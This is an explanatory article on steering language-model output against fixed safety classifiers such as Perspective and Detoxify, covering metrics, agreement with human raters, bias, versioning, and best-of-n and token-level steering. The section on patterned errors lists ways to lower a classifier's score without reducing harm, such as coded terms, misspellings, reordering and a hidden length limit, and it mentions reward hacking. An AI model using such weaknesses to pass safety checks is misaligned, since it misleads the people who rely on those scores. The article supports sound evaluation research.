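# Optimising generated text against a fixed safety classifier, and when its scores stop matching human judgement

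## What does it mean to optimise text against a fixed safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be toxic or otherwise harmful, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Websites use these classifiers to moderate comments. Developers and researchers also use them to steer language models, the programs behind chatbots, by searching the texts a model could produce for one with a low score. The classifier is fixed, or frozen, if its parameters (the numbers set by training) do not change during this search. Much of the steering happens at inference time, when a trained model produces text, and does not change the language model's parameters either.

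Developers use a classifier mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) also point out, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, that highly toxic material can do raters lasting psychological harm. A classifier can score millions of texts. But developers want text that people find safe, and a low score is only evidence of that. The strength of this evidence may depend on how hard somebody has searched for a low score.

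### From a prompt to a text

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The user supplies the opening text, called the prompt, and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to many continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely token.

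The model first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, the token's input embedding. In Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each embedding holds 4,096 numbers. A prompt of *T* tokens thus becomes a matrix *X* with *T* rows. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) write *f*(*X*) for the text that the model *f* generates from *X*. This notation is useful because embeddings are continuous, so one can shift an embedding by any small amount and see how the output changes, whereas one can only swap a word for another word.

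### From a text to a score

Safety classifiers are often language models with a different final layer. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one. The researchers took a small GPT model and replaced its final layer, which predicts the next token, with eight small networks, one for each category of undesired content. Each network outputs a single number. They then trained the model on texts that people had labelled, adjusting its parameters until the numbers matched the labels reasonably well.

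To act on such a score, a developer compares it with a threshold. Research on toxicity mostly uses 0.5, but that value is a convention. In a GitHub discussion of one open-source classifier, one person replying suggested starting at 0.7 and added that the choice depends on which kind of error the user can tolerate.

The score measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, but it is easy to misread as a measure of severity. The same discussion quotes the documentation of the Perspective API, a widely used classifier, where a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight in ten readers would perceive the comment as toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scored 0.7 need not be nastier than one scored 0.5, because the higher score only reflects more certainty in the prediction. A method that lowers a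 score from 0.4 to 0.1 has therefore made the classifier more confident that the text is harmless, but it may not have made the text milder.

A scorer is any function that gives a text a number, such as a classifier, a reward model (which developers train to predict human preferences) or a language model that acts as a judge. Three safety classifiers appear repeatedly in the research on steering.

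The Perspective API, made by Google's Jigsaw unit, mainly scores text for toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. It also scores attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Its developers train it on comments labelled by people. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that works directly on the bytes of a text, partly to make it robust to misspellings and emojis. Perspective has been the standard tool in academic research on toxicity, but Jigsaw will shut it down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

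Detoxify is a family of open-source classifiers from the company Unitary. Anyone can download them and run them locally. The model card for *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of these classifiers, lists three sets of online comments as training data. Jigsaw released these sets for public competitions, with toxicity labels that combine the ratings of up to ten annotators.

The OpenAI Moderation API covers more kinds of harm than Perspective. OpenAI's current guide lists 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and advice on illicit acts. Each category gets a score between 0 and 1, and the API also returns a yes-or-no flag. A polite set of instructions for a crime would fall outside Perspective's definition of toxicity but inside OpenAI's "illicit" category, so "safe" means something different for each scorer.

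Of the three classifiers, Perspective and the Moderation API are fixed only in a loose sense, because they run on their owners' servers and the owners replace the underlying models from time to time. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts in February 2023, Perspective rated 11,676 of them as toxic, down from 21,744 in 2020. A hosted classifier is therefore fixed for the length of an experiment at best. A downloaded copy of Detoxify stays the same, but a researcher still has to say which copy they used. According to the model card, the versions on the Hugging Face website give different results from Unitary's own library.

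### Filter, objective, evaluator

Markov and colleagues write that a strong classifier helps with "moderating, evaluating, and guiding" models. These are separate jobs, and much of the difficulty with classifier scores comes from treating them as one.

When used as a filter, the classifier helps decide what happens to text that has already been written. A platform might hide a comment that scores above the threshold or send it to a moderator. The commenter usually wrote it without consulting the score.

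When the classifier is used as an objective, its scores influence which text is generated. The software compares possible outputs, or changes the model's input, to find text that scores lower. This differs only slightly from filtering. A filter blocks an output and stops, but if the software keeps drawing new texts from the model until one passes, it is searching for a low score.

As an evaluator, the classifier measures how well a model or method performed, typically by averaging scores over thousands of outputs, too many for people to read. A single study can use the same classifier in more than one of these roles. Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier to filter a model's outputs and Perspective for evaluation, but they also used Perspective scores to filter the training data of some of the models they evaluated. Saglam and Kalogerias optimised against Perspective and also reported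 Perspective scores, with Detoxify as a supplementary check.

### The objective and what it stands in for

Write *h* for the scorer, so that *h*(*y*) is the score of a text *y*. In the version where the method changes the prompt's embeddings, the task is:

minimise *h*(*f*(*X*)) over *X*.

Since *f*(*X*) is random, in practice this means averaging over several draws, or using a single draw at a temperature low enough that the draws barely differ. If a scorer gives a separate score for each category, those scores must also be combined into a single number. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) combines the OpenAI Moderation API's scores by defining *h* as the highest category score, so a text counts as safe only if it scores low in every category.

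Other methods leave the prompt alone and change how the software picks continuations. If *p* is the model's original probability distribution over continuations and *q* is the steered one, the task is to choose *q* so that the average of *h*(*y*), with *y* drawn from *q*, is as small as possible while *q* stays reasonably close to *p*. Without the closeness condition, the best solution would be to return the lowest-scoring text whatever the prompt was.

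This small example uses invented scores. The prompt is "When the referee blew the final whistle, the home fans", and the model has three possible continuations, each with probability one third.

| Continuation | Score |
|---|---|
| sang until the players had left the pitch. | 0.03 |
| cheered like hell for their goalkeeper. | 0.62 |
| remarked that people from his village never could tell right from wrong. | 0.14 |

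The average score is 0.26. A method that always returns the song lowers it to 0.03. A weaker method that only excludes continuations scoring above 0.5 returns the first or the third, each with probability one half, which gives an average of 0.085.

The score *h* is the proxy, the quantity that the method optimises. The target is what people want, which here is text that human raters judge safe. Welbl and colleagues write that the benefits of reducing toxicity "must ultimately be defined by human judgement". They also note that judgements of toxicity vary with the rater's cultural background and the context the rater infers. The target is therefore somewhat imprecise, and in practice researchers settle for an average over several raters.

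### Measuring the result

Most studies of toxicity in generated text use the *RealToxicityPrompts* benchmark, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2020. They scored sentences from a large collection of English web text with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They then kept the first half of each sentence as a prompt. This gave about 100,000 prompts, averaging roughly 12 tokens each, and Perspective rated about 22,000 of them toxic.

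For each prompt, the model under test generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every one. Two figures summarise the result:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. It describes the model's worst output in a batch.
- The toxic rate, which Gehman and colleagues call toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5.

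The football example has three continuations instead of 25. Their maximum score is 0.62, so the prompt counts towards the toxic rate even though the other two score low. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxic rate of 48% on non-toxic prompts.

Both figures rise with the number of continuations the researcher draws, because a larger batch is more likely to include a highly toxic one. Without a prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Saglam and Kalogerias draw three continuations per prompt at low temperature, so their toxic rates are not comparable with those from the original protocol.

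A model that answered every prompt with a blank page would do perfectly on both figures, so studies also report some measure of what the steering has cost. The commonest is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a reference language model *r*. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *r*(*yᵢ* | everything before *yᵢ*) ).

If the reference model gave each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Researchers usually read a lower value as more fluent text, but perplexity is a rough guide to quality at best, because dull or repetitive text is also easy to predict. The value also depends on the reference model. Saglam and Kalogerias use a larger model from the same family as the one they steer.

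KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures something else, the distance that steering has moved the whole output distribution from where it started:

KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log( *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) ),

with the sum running over all possible continuations. It is zero when *q* and *p* are identical and grows as *q* piles probability onto texts that the original model would rarely have produced. In the example, ruling out the second continuation costs log 1.5, or about 0.41. Always returning the first costs log 3, about 1.10. KL divergence carries no information about whether the move was a good one, but it gives a common scale for how strong the optimisation is.

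### False alarms and misses

A classifier with a threshold can disagree with human raters by flagging safe text (a false alarm) or passing harmful text (a miss). In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call the corresponding failures in moderation systems over-moderation and under-moderation, and found both in the commercial services they audited. For a given classifier, raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

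False alarms often come from single words. Unitary warns in Detoxify's model card that the classifier is likely to label a comment containing a swear word as toxic, whatever the author's tone. An early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. According to OpenAI's guide, a chatbot's refusal can also be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it declines to help with. Classifiers tend to miss harmful text when the usual words are absent or disguised. Markov and colleagues found their model weak on deliberate misspellings, and Hartmann and colleagues found that all the services they tested let through too much hate speech that uses insinuation without slurs.

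When the classifier becomes an objective, its false alarms steer the model away from acceptable text, which makes the output less varied and perhaps less useful. Its misses allow the search to settle on harmful text, because that text gets a low score. Both errors occur in the football example. Most readers would see nothing wrong with cheering like hell for a goalkeeper, and many would object to the remark about the referee's village, but the weaker method removes the cheer and keeps the remark. The average score falls from 0.26 to 0.085, while the chance of an objectionable continuation rises from one third to one half.

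## How well do safety classifiers agree with people before any optimisation?

Safety classifiers disagree with people about some texts even when nobody is searching for a low score. Researchers need to know the initial level of disagreement to show that optimisation increases it. One baseline for Perspective comes from a footnote in *RealToxicityPrompts*, which reports 88% agreement with human raters at a threshold of 0.5, based on a fairly small check.

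Gehman and colleagues sampled 100 documents from the collection of English web text that also supplied their prompts. The paper's first three authors judged whether each document was toxic, and their pairwise agreement with Perspective was 88%. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when paired values lie on a rising straight line, was 0.83. For 100 texts generated by GPT-2, agreement was 80% and the correlation was 0.65. These figures appear to use a toxicity threshold of 0.5, which is set in the main text but not restated in the footnote that reports them.

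The 80% is the better baseline for work on steering, because the texts come from a language model. Both samples are small, though. With 100 texts, chance alone can move a figure like 88% by about six points in either direction, so the gap between 88% and 80% could be luck. The drop in correlation is harder to explain by chance.

### How the mix of texts changes the figure

Percentage agreement is easy to misread when harmful text is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows how it would do on two sets of 1,000 comments.

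| Measure | Half the comments toxic | 2% of the comments toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that raters also call toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

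Kappa corrects agreement for chance. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect from two parties who label at random with their usual frequencies, then

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The classifier has the same error rates in both columns, but F1 falls by more than half while plain agreement rises slightly. A classifier that flagged nothing would agree with people on 98% of the second set. If steering a model works, harmful text becomes rarer, so precision and F1 can be lower after steering than before, even though the classifier is no worse at telling harmful text from harmless.

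A widely used measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it does not depend on how common toxic comments are. Gehman and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for Perspective, using a model trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. However, *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. Good results on these benchmarks therefore show that the classifier reproduces the scheme, but not necessarily that it detects what readers find toxic.

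### Other comparisons with human raters

The lowest figure comes from Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025, cited by Hartmann and colleagues), who compared Perspective scores with human coding of incivility in congressional tweets. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. If precision and recall were equal, about two thirds of the flagged tweets would have been civil, and the classifier would have missed about two thirds of the uncivil ones. Part of the gap arises because Perspective's developers trained it to detect something slightly different from political incivility. F1 also tends to be low when the thing being detected is rare. The result is therefore a poor baseline for chatbot output, but it does show the risk of using Perspective to measure a notion of safety it was not built for.

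*Why So Toxic?* (2022) compared Perspective's labels for chatbot-written text with the majority vote of three of the paper's authors, and reported a precision of 0.53, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.58. The raters found nearly half of the flagged text acceptable, and Perspective missed over a third of the text they found toxic. The paper still describes Perspective as accurate enough for its purposes. Another classifier, DSC, did worse overall, with a precision of 0.78 but a recall of 0.27.

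In the same study, Perspective agreed with a third classifier, ToxicBert, on 96.1% of decisions. This is not a substitute for agreement with people, because classifiers trained on similar data can share errors. *Whispering Experts* (2024) reports that, in a search for an open replacement for Perspective, most classifiers trained on other data agreed with it less, even though they were reasonable toxicity classifiers.

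*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) reports the most favourable comparison. Three of its authors labelled a sample of model outputs and reached a kappa of 0.88. Adding Perspective as a fourth annotator, with a threshold of 0.3, left kappa at 0.88. They seem to have chosen that threshold using the same texts, which would inflate the agreement. On another subset, kappa was 0.86 among the three people and 0.72 with Perspective included. Four annotators form six pairs, three of which are purely human. If all pairs count about equally, kappa between Perspective and each person averaged only around 0.58 on that subset.

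Agreement can also be weaker in one part of the scale than an overall figure suggests. Welbl and colleagues found this when they sorted an undetoxified model's continuations of non-toxic prompts into four bands by Perspective score. The rank correlation between the scores and human ratings was 0.28 in the lowest band and −0.11 in the highest. Correlations usually shrink when the scores in a group are close together, but in the highest band the scores seem to have been almost useless for predicting which texts people would find worse.

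### What a score of 0.5 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic. Jigsaw calibrated Perspective with isotonic regression, which adjusts the raw scores to match the share of toxic texts in a reference set, using a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. Gehman and colleagues therefore write that one can read the score as a probability of toxicity.

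Hartmann and colleagues disagree. According to Jigsaw's technical documentation, the reference set was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real collection of text. They conclude that the score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. The two accounts of the procedure are compatible, because the score can be a sound probability within an artificial population but still need adjusting before anyone applies it to a real one.

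The adjustment is simple if toxic and harmless texts each resemble those in the reference set, and only the proportions differ. Let *s* be the score and π the share of toxic text in the collection. Bayes' rule then gives

P(toxic | *s*) = *s*π / ( *s*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π) ).

At *s* = 0.5 this equals π. A text that scores 0.5 is as typical of the harmless half of the reference set as of the toxic half, so its score doesn't change the estimated chance that it is toxic. If 5% of texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.5 has a 5% chance of being toxic. That chance rises to 11% at a score of 0.7, 32% at 0.9 and 50% at 0.95. The formula's assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, especially for machine-generated text, but when toxic text is rare, the chance that a text is toxic is clearly lower than its score, so most texts just above 0.5 are probably harmless.

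Perspective's documentation treats the score as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, and Jigsaw's public training data give some support to this reading. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic* reports that almost 9,000 people rated the comments, with 3 to 10 rating each one, so that models could learn to predict the probability that an individual would find a comment toxic. On this reading, a score of 0.5 could mean either that the comment consistently divides readers or that readers would all judge it the same way but the classifier can't tell how.

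Researchers should therefore check a threshold of 0.5 against human ratings of their own texts. They should also check the toxic rate, which may differ a good deal from the share of prompts that led to text people would call toxic. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research effort behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

### Errors that follow a pattern

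Averaging over many texts removes much of the effect of random errors, but several of Perspective's known errors are systematic, so a larger sample does not reduce them.

The best-documented errors involve the names of groups. In slides by Jigsaw, hosted by the conference organiser Data Council, a naively trained model gives harmless sentences toxicity scores of 0.82 ("The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today") and 0.46 (a plain definition of the word "Muslim"). According to Jigsaw, frequently attacked groups are over-represented in toxic comments, so the model learns to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. To correct this, Jigsaw added 4,620 non-toxic examples from Wikipedia articles to an original training set of 127,820. Hartmann and colleagues credit Jigsaw with publishing the fault and running a public competition on it, which they call rare among commercial providers. They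 also cite later studies in which Perspective still disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves.

Text in African-American English also tends to get scores that are too high. Gehman and colleagues attribute such biases partly to the classifiers' heavy reliance on swearwords, slurs and other "bad" words. Researchers have found the same pattern in academic classifiers, but they cannot trace its cause in Perspective because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or exactly how they worked.

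The German case shows how large a language bias can be. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, scored about 2.7 million tweets from European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. To check whether German speakers wrote harsher tweets, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012.

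The drop probably didn't happen because machine translation softened insults. Italian tweets kept almost the same scores when translated into English, and Italian tweets translated into German showed the bias again. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, although encyclopaedia entries are rarely abusive. In the German-speaking countries, a handful of exact values accounted for more than 10% of all scores. The researchers could not find particular words that explained this, and they suspect a fault in the model.

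In a random sample of 10,000 German tweets, the median difference between the Perspective scores of a tweet and its English translation was 0.085. Despite this small median difference, a moderator who relied on the scores at a threshold of 0.7, which Perspective's documentation recommends, would remove ten times more tweets in German than in translation. Nogara and colleagues report that the gap grows with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because the gap is calculated from the German score.

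Classifiers can also score harmful text too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Nogara and colleagues describe work on antisemitic messages in German, where widely known codes lowered the scores substantially. They also cite a study in which changing a sentence from active to passive voice, or reordering its words, changed the score significantly. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that the published documentation omits. A writer or a search procedure could use any of these weaknesses to lower the score without making the text less harmful.

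### Disagreement among the raters

People disagree about which comments are toxic, so human judgement is a less stable standard than a single agreement figure suggests. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, participants rated comments on a scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". They chose "not toxic" for 53% of the dataset and one of the two strongest labels for 8%. They disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, though one person choosing "slightly toxic" and another "not toxic" may be enough to count as disagreement.

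Part of the disagreement depends on who the raters are. A study listed among Jigsaw's research found that rater identity had a statistically significant effect on toxicity labels for comments about identity. Averaging the ratings does not remove this effect if some groups are overrepresented among the raters.

Disagreement among raters limits how often any classifier can agree with them. If 70% of readers would call a comment toxic, "toxic" is the best possible label, but it will match a randomly chosen reader's judgement only 70% of the time. If readers split 70–30 in this way on half the comments in a test and are unanimous about the rest, no classifier can average more than 85% agreement with individual raters.

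Researchers often use a majority vote to get around the problem, which helps less than one might expect when the panel is small. With three random readers, the chance that at least two call the comment toxic is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Even a classifier that always matched the majority of all readers would disagree with the panel on about 22% of such comments, so some of the apparent classifier error in a small study is noise in the human labels.

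Agreement also depends on who the raters are. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, *Why So Toxic?* and the vision-language study, they were three of the paper's authors. Colleagues on the same project probably share a definition of toxicity, which may explain the kappa of 0.88 among the three raters in the vision-language study. A classifier's agreement with such a panel could be quite different from its agreement with the public, and it is hard to predict which would be higher. For a before-and-after comparison, it is safest to use the same kind of raters and ask them the same question both times.

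### Whether a "fixed" classifier stays the same

An agreement figure applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested. Gehman and colleagues describe the 2020 version of Perspective as a convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects local patterns in its input. Jigsaw has since moved to a different design, so the 88% and 80% figures describe a model that is no longer in service. Its replacement may not agree with people equally well.

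Pozzobon and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* in 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell by roughly half. The paper reports a net reduction of 49%, although its counts work out at 46%. The rescoring also moved 232 prompts from non-toxic to toxic. Scores changed most at the top of the scale. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored between 0.75 and 1, only 5,228 stayed in that range.

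The same researchers then rescored the published outputs of 37 language models from HELM, a public benchmark that compares models on many tasks. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of outputs that Perspective classifies as toxic. That share changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed. Most of the score changes were small, and the least toxic models roughly kept their places, so the benchmark was least reliable in the middle of the table, where small differences decide the order.

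The most worrying case for research on steering is UDDIA, a detoxification method that was only a few months old at the time. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% after rescoring. A paper that compared its own new scores with UDDIA's published ones could have reported an improvement of almost ten points that came entirely from the change in the classifier. The update also didn't affect every method equally. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA scored as more toxic than before, and a version of GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text scored as less toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such large changes. They did not collect human ratings, so their results don't show whether the newer version was closer to human judgement or further from it. They recommend rescoring all texts at the same time and publishing the date.

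That advice applies only until Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. To preserve what they could, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and released scores for 5.9 million texts. They recorded the time of each query because Perspective exposes no version number. The archive, which includes *RealToxicityPrompts*, will let researchers check how this last version scored existing texts. It cannot score new ones, so researchers cannot use it as an objective for steering, and nobody will be able to repeat an experiment that optimised against Perspective.

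The alternatives solve only part of the problem. A copy of Detoxify will outlast Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues note that its training data carry over Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. The name of OpenAI's moderation service always points to the latest model. Newer guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with downloadable weights that take a written safety policy as input along with the text. Developers can define "harmful" themselves, but rewording the policy changes the scorer even if the weights stay the same. A guard model's measured agreement with human raters therefore applies only to the policy wording used in the comparison.

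## How can a classifier steer the choice of samples and words?

Safety classifiers score finished text, so the simplest way to steer with one is to have a language model write several texts and keep the one that scores best. Other methods use a score to change the probability of each word while the model is writing. Neither approach changes the prompt, unlike methods that search over the prompt's embeddings.

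### Choosing among finished texts

In rejection sampling, the software keeps drawing texts until one scores below a threshold. The output follows the model's original distribution, restricted to the texts that pass. If a share *a* of texts pass, the software needs 1/*a* draws on average, and the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/*a*) nats.

With a strict threshold the software may have to draw for a very long time, so developers cap the number of attempts. Welbl and colleagues drew at most four samples per prompt and stopped at the first one that scored below 0.01. If none did, they returned the lowest-scoring of the four. This fallback is a method in its own right, called best-of-n:

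1. Draw *n* texts independently from the model, all for the same prompt.
2. Score each text with the classifier.
3. Return the text with the best score.

Best-of-*n* needs only samples and scores, so it works even with a model that developers can reach only through an API. In the football example with *n* = 4, the software returns the song if it appears among the four samples, which happens with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80. The probability is 0.19 for the remark about the referee's village and 0.01 for the cheer.

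A standard formula describes how far best-of-n moves the output. Suppose that no two texts have the same score and that no text is likely enough to come up twice. Let *u* be the share of the model's texts that score worse than the returned one. For a single random draw, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* draws it has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and so

KL = ∫ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

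The formula gives 0.64 nats for *n* = 4, 1.84 for *n* = 16 and 5.91 for *n* = 1,000. Researchers used to treat it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, the model has two equally likely outputs, and the true divergence stays below log 2 (0.69) however large *n* becomes. In the football example, the true divergence is 0.56 for *n* = 4 and 1.09 for *n* = 16. The formula is accurate when *n*² times the probability of the most likely text is far below 1. This is usually true of long texts at ordinary temperatures, but probably not at very low temperatures, where the draws barely differ.

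The classifier does not appear in the formula, so best-of-16 moves the output just as far with a useless scorer as with a perfect one, though in a different direction. Each additional nat of distance takes nearly three times as many samples. The gain in score also levels off. According to Beirami and colleagues, the scorer ranks the returned text above a fresh draw from the original model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 80% for *n* = 4 and 94% for *n* = 16.

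### The distribution these methods approximate

It helps to turn the score around, so that higher is better. Let *s*(*y*) = 1 − *h*(*y*), where *h* is the toxicity score. A developer who wants a high average *s* without straying far from the original distribution *p* can look for the *q* that maximises

average of *s* under *q* − (1/λ) KL(*q*‖*p*).

The solution is the original distribution reweighted by the exponential of the score:

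*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(λ*s*(*y*)) / *Z*, with *Z* = Σ *p*(*y*′) exp(λ*s*(*y*′)).

λ sets how strong the steering is. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and as λ grows the probability concentrates on the best-scoring text. No other distribution reaches the same average score as *q* with a smaller KL divergence, so *q* is ideal for the score, but not necessarily for what people want. With λ = 5 in the football example, the song gets probability 0.61, the cheer 0.03 and the remark about the village 0.35, which is slightly more than its initial 1/3.

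*Z* is hard to compute because it sums over every possible text. The model that Welbl and colleagues steered has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token continuations. Generating one token at a time does not help, because the correct probability of each token depends on every way the text could continue. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls this distribution impossible to realise in practice.

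That claim is slightly too strong when the score has a known maximum. The software could draw a text from the original model, keep it with probability exp(−λ*h*(*y*)), and otherwise try again. The texts it kept would follow *q* exactly. But the number of attempts has no upper limit, and the average can be as high as e^λ, or about 22,000 at λ = 10. With a fixed number of samples, the software generally can't sample from *q* exactly.

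Soft best-of-n is an approximation that does fit a fixed budget. The software draws and scores *n* texts as before, but then picks one at random, choosing text *i* with probability

exp(λ*s*(*yᵢ*)) / Σ exp(λ*s*(*yⱼ*)).

The sum now has only *n* terms. The temperature is 1/λ. As it approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at a very high temperature all *n* texts are equally likely, which gives back the original model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, uses λ for the temperature itself, whereas Khalaf and colleagues use it for the inverse, as here. A large λ therefore means weak steering in the 2025 paper but strong steering here. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an equivalent method that adds random noise to each score, in proportion to the temperature, and picks the text with the highest total.

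For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the ideal *q* and the method's output is at most sinh²(λ/2)/*n*. This guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats with 14 samples at λ = 2 and about 370 at λ = 5. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer samples will often be enough, but a small batch may not contain the rare texts that strong steering favours.

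Soft best-of-n has two settings to tune. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one. It sets the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, then runs ordinary best-of-n. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal distribution with the same average score.

### Changing the probability of each word

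Sampling methods waste a lot of text, because the software discards *n* − 1 of every *n* texts it generates. Steering each token avoids this, and the ideal distribution shows what the correct steering would be. The probability of a next word *w* should be proportional to

*p*(*w* | text so far) × the average of exp(λ*s*(*y*)) over all the ways the model could finish after *w*.

Nobody can compute that average, so each token-level method puts something cheaper in its place.

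PPLM, from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, changes the model's hidden states. While writing, a language model stores intermediate vectors for all earlier tokens and uses them to compute the next one. Call these vectors *H*. PPLM attaches a small classifier to the model's last hidden layer and computes the gradient, the direction of change in *H* that most increases the probability of the desired attribute *a*, such as "non-toxic". It then updates a shift Δ*H*, which starts at zero:

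Δ*H* ← Δ*H* + α **g** / ‖**g**‖^γ, where **g** = ∇ log P(*a* | *H* + Δ*H*).

Here α is the step size and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the update. After 3 to 10 such steps, the software recomputes the next-token probabilities and draws a token. The classifier has only about 1,000 trained parameters per attribute, on top of a GPT-2 model with 345 million. But the method requires full access to the language model's internals, including gradients.

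Dathathri and colleagues warned that their method, "left unchecked", quickly produces unrealistic text that fools the classifier. To guard against this, they penalised the KL divergence from the original next-token distribution. They also drew each token from a weighted geometric average of the steered and original distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the steered one.

PPLM is also slow. With a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters, it took 3.1 seconds per token, against 0.06 without steering, according to Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*. Their own method took 0.095 seconds. GeDi uses a second, smaller language model, trained on labelled text with the label placed in front. This model can give the probability of a text under the label "safe" and under the label "toxic". If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these into a classification:

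P(safe | text) = P(text | safe) / ( P(text | safe) + P(text | toxic) ).

The software then draws the next word from

*q*(*w*) ∝ *p*(*w*) × P(safe | text so far, *w*)^ω,

where an exponent ω above 1 strengthens the steering. In practice Krause and colleagues also adjust for the length of the text and remove words with a low probability of being safe. The speed comes from the use of a generator as the classifier. Two passes through the smaller model, one for each label, cover every word in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of 20,000 or more candidates. GeDi needs the main model's next-token probabilities, and both models must divide text into tokens in the same way.

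Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, split the work between two language models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. Language models first compute a number called a logit for each token, and the softmax function exponentiates these numbers and scales them to add up to 1. If *z*, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new distribution is

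softmax( *z* + α(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻) ), or equivalently *q*(*w*) ∝ *p*(*w*) × ( *p*⁺(*w*) / *p*⁻(*w*) )^α.

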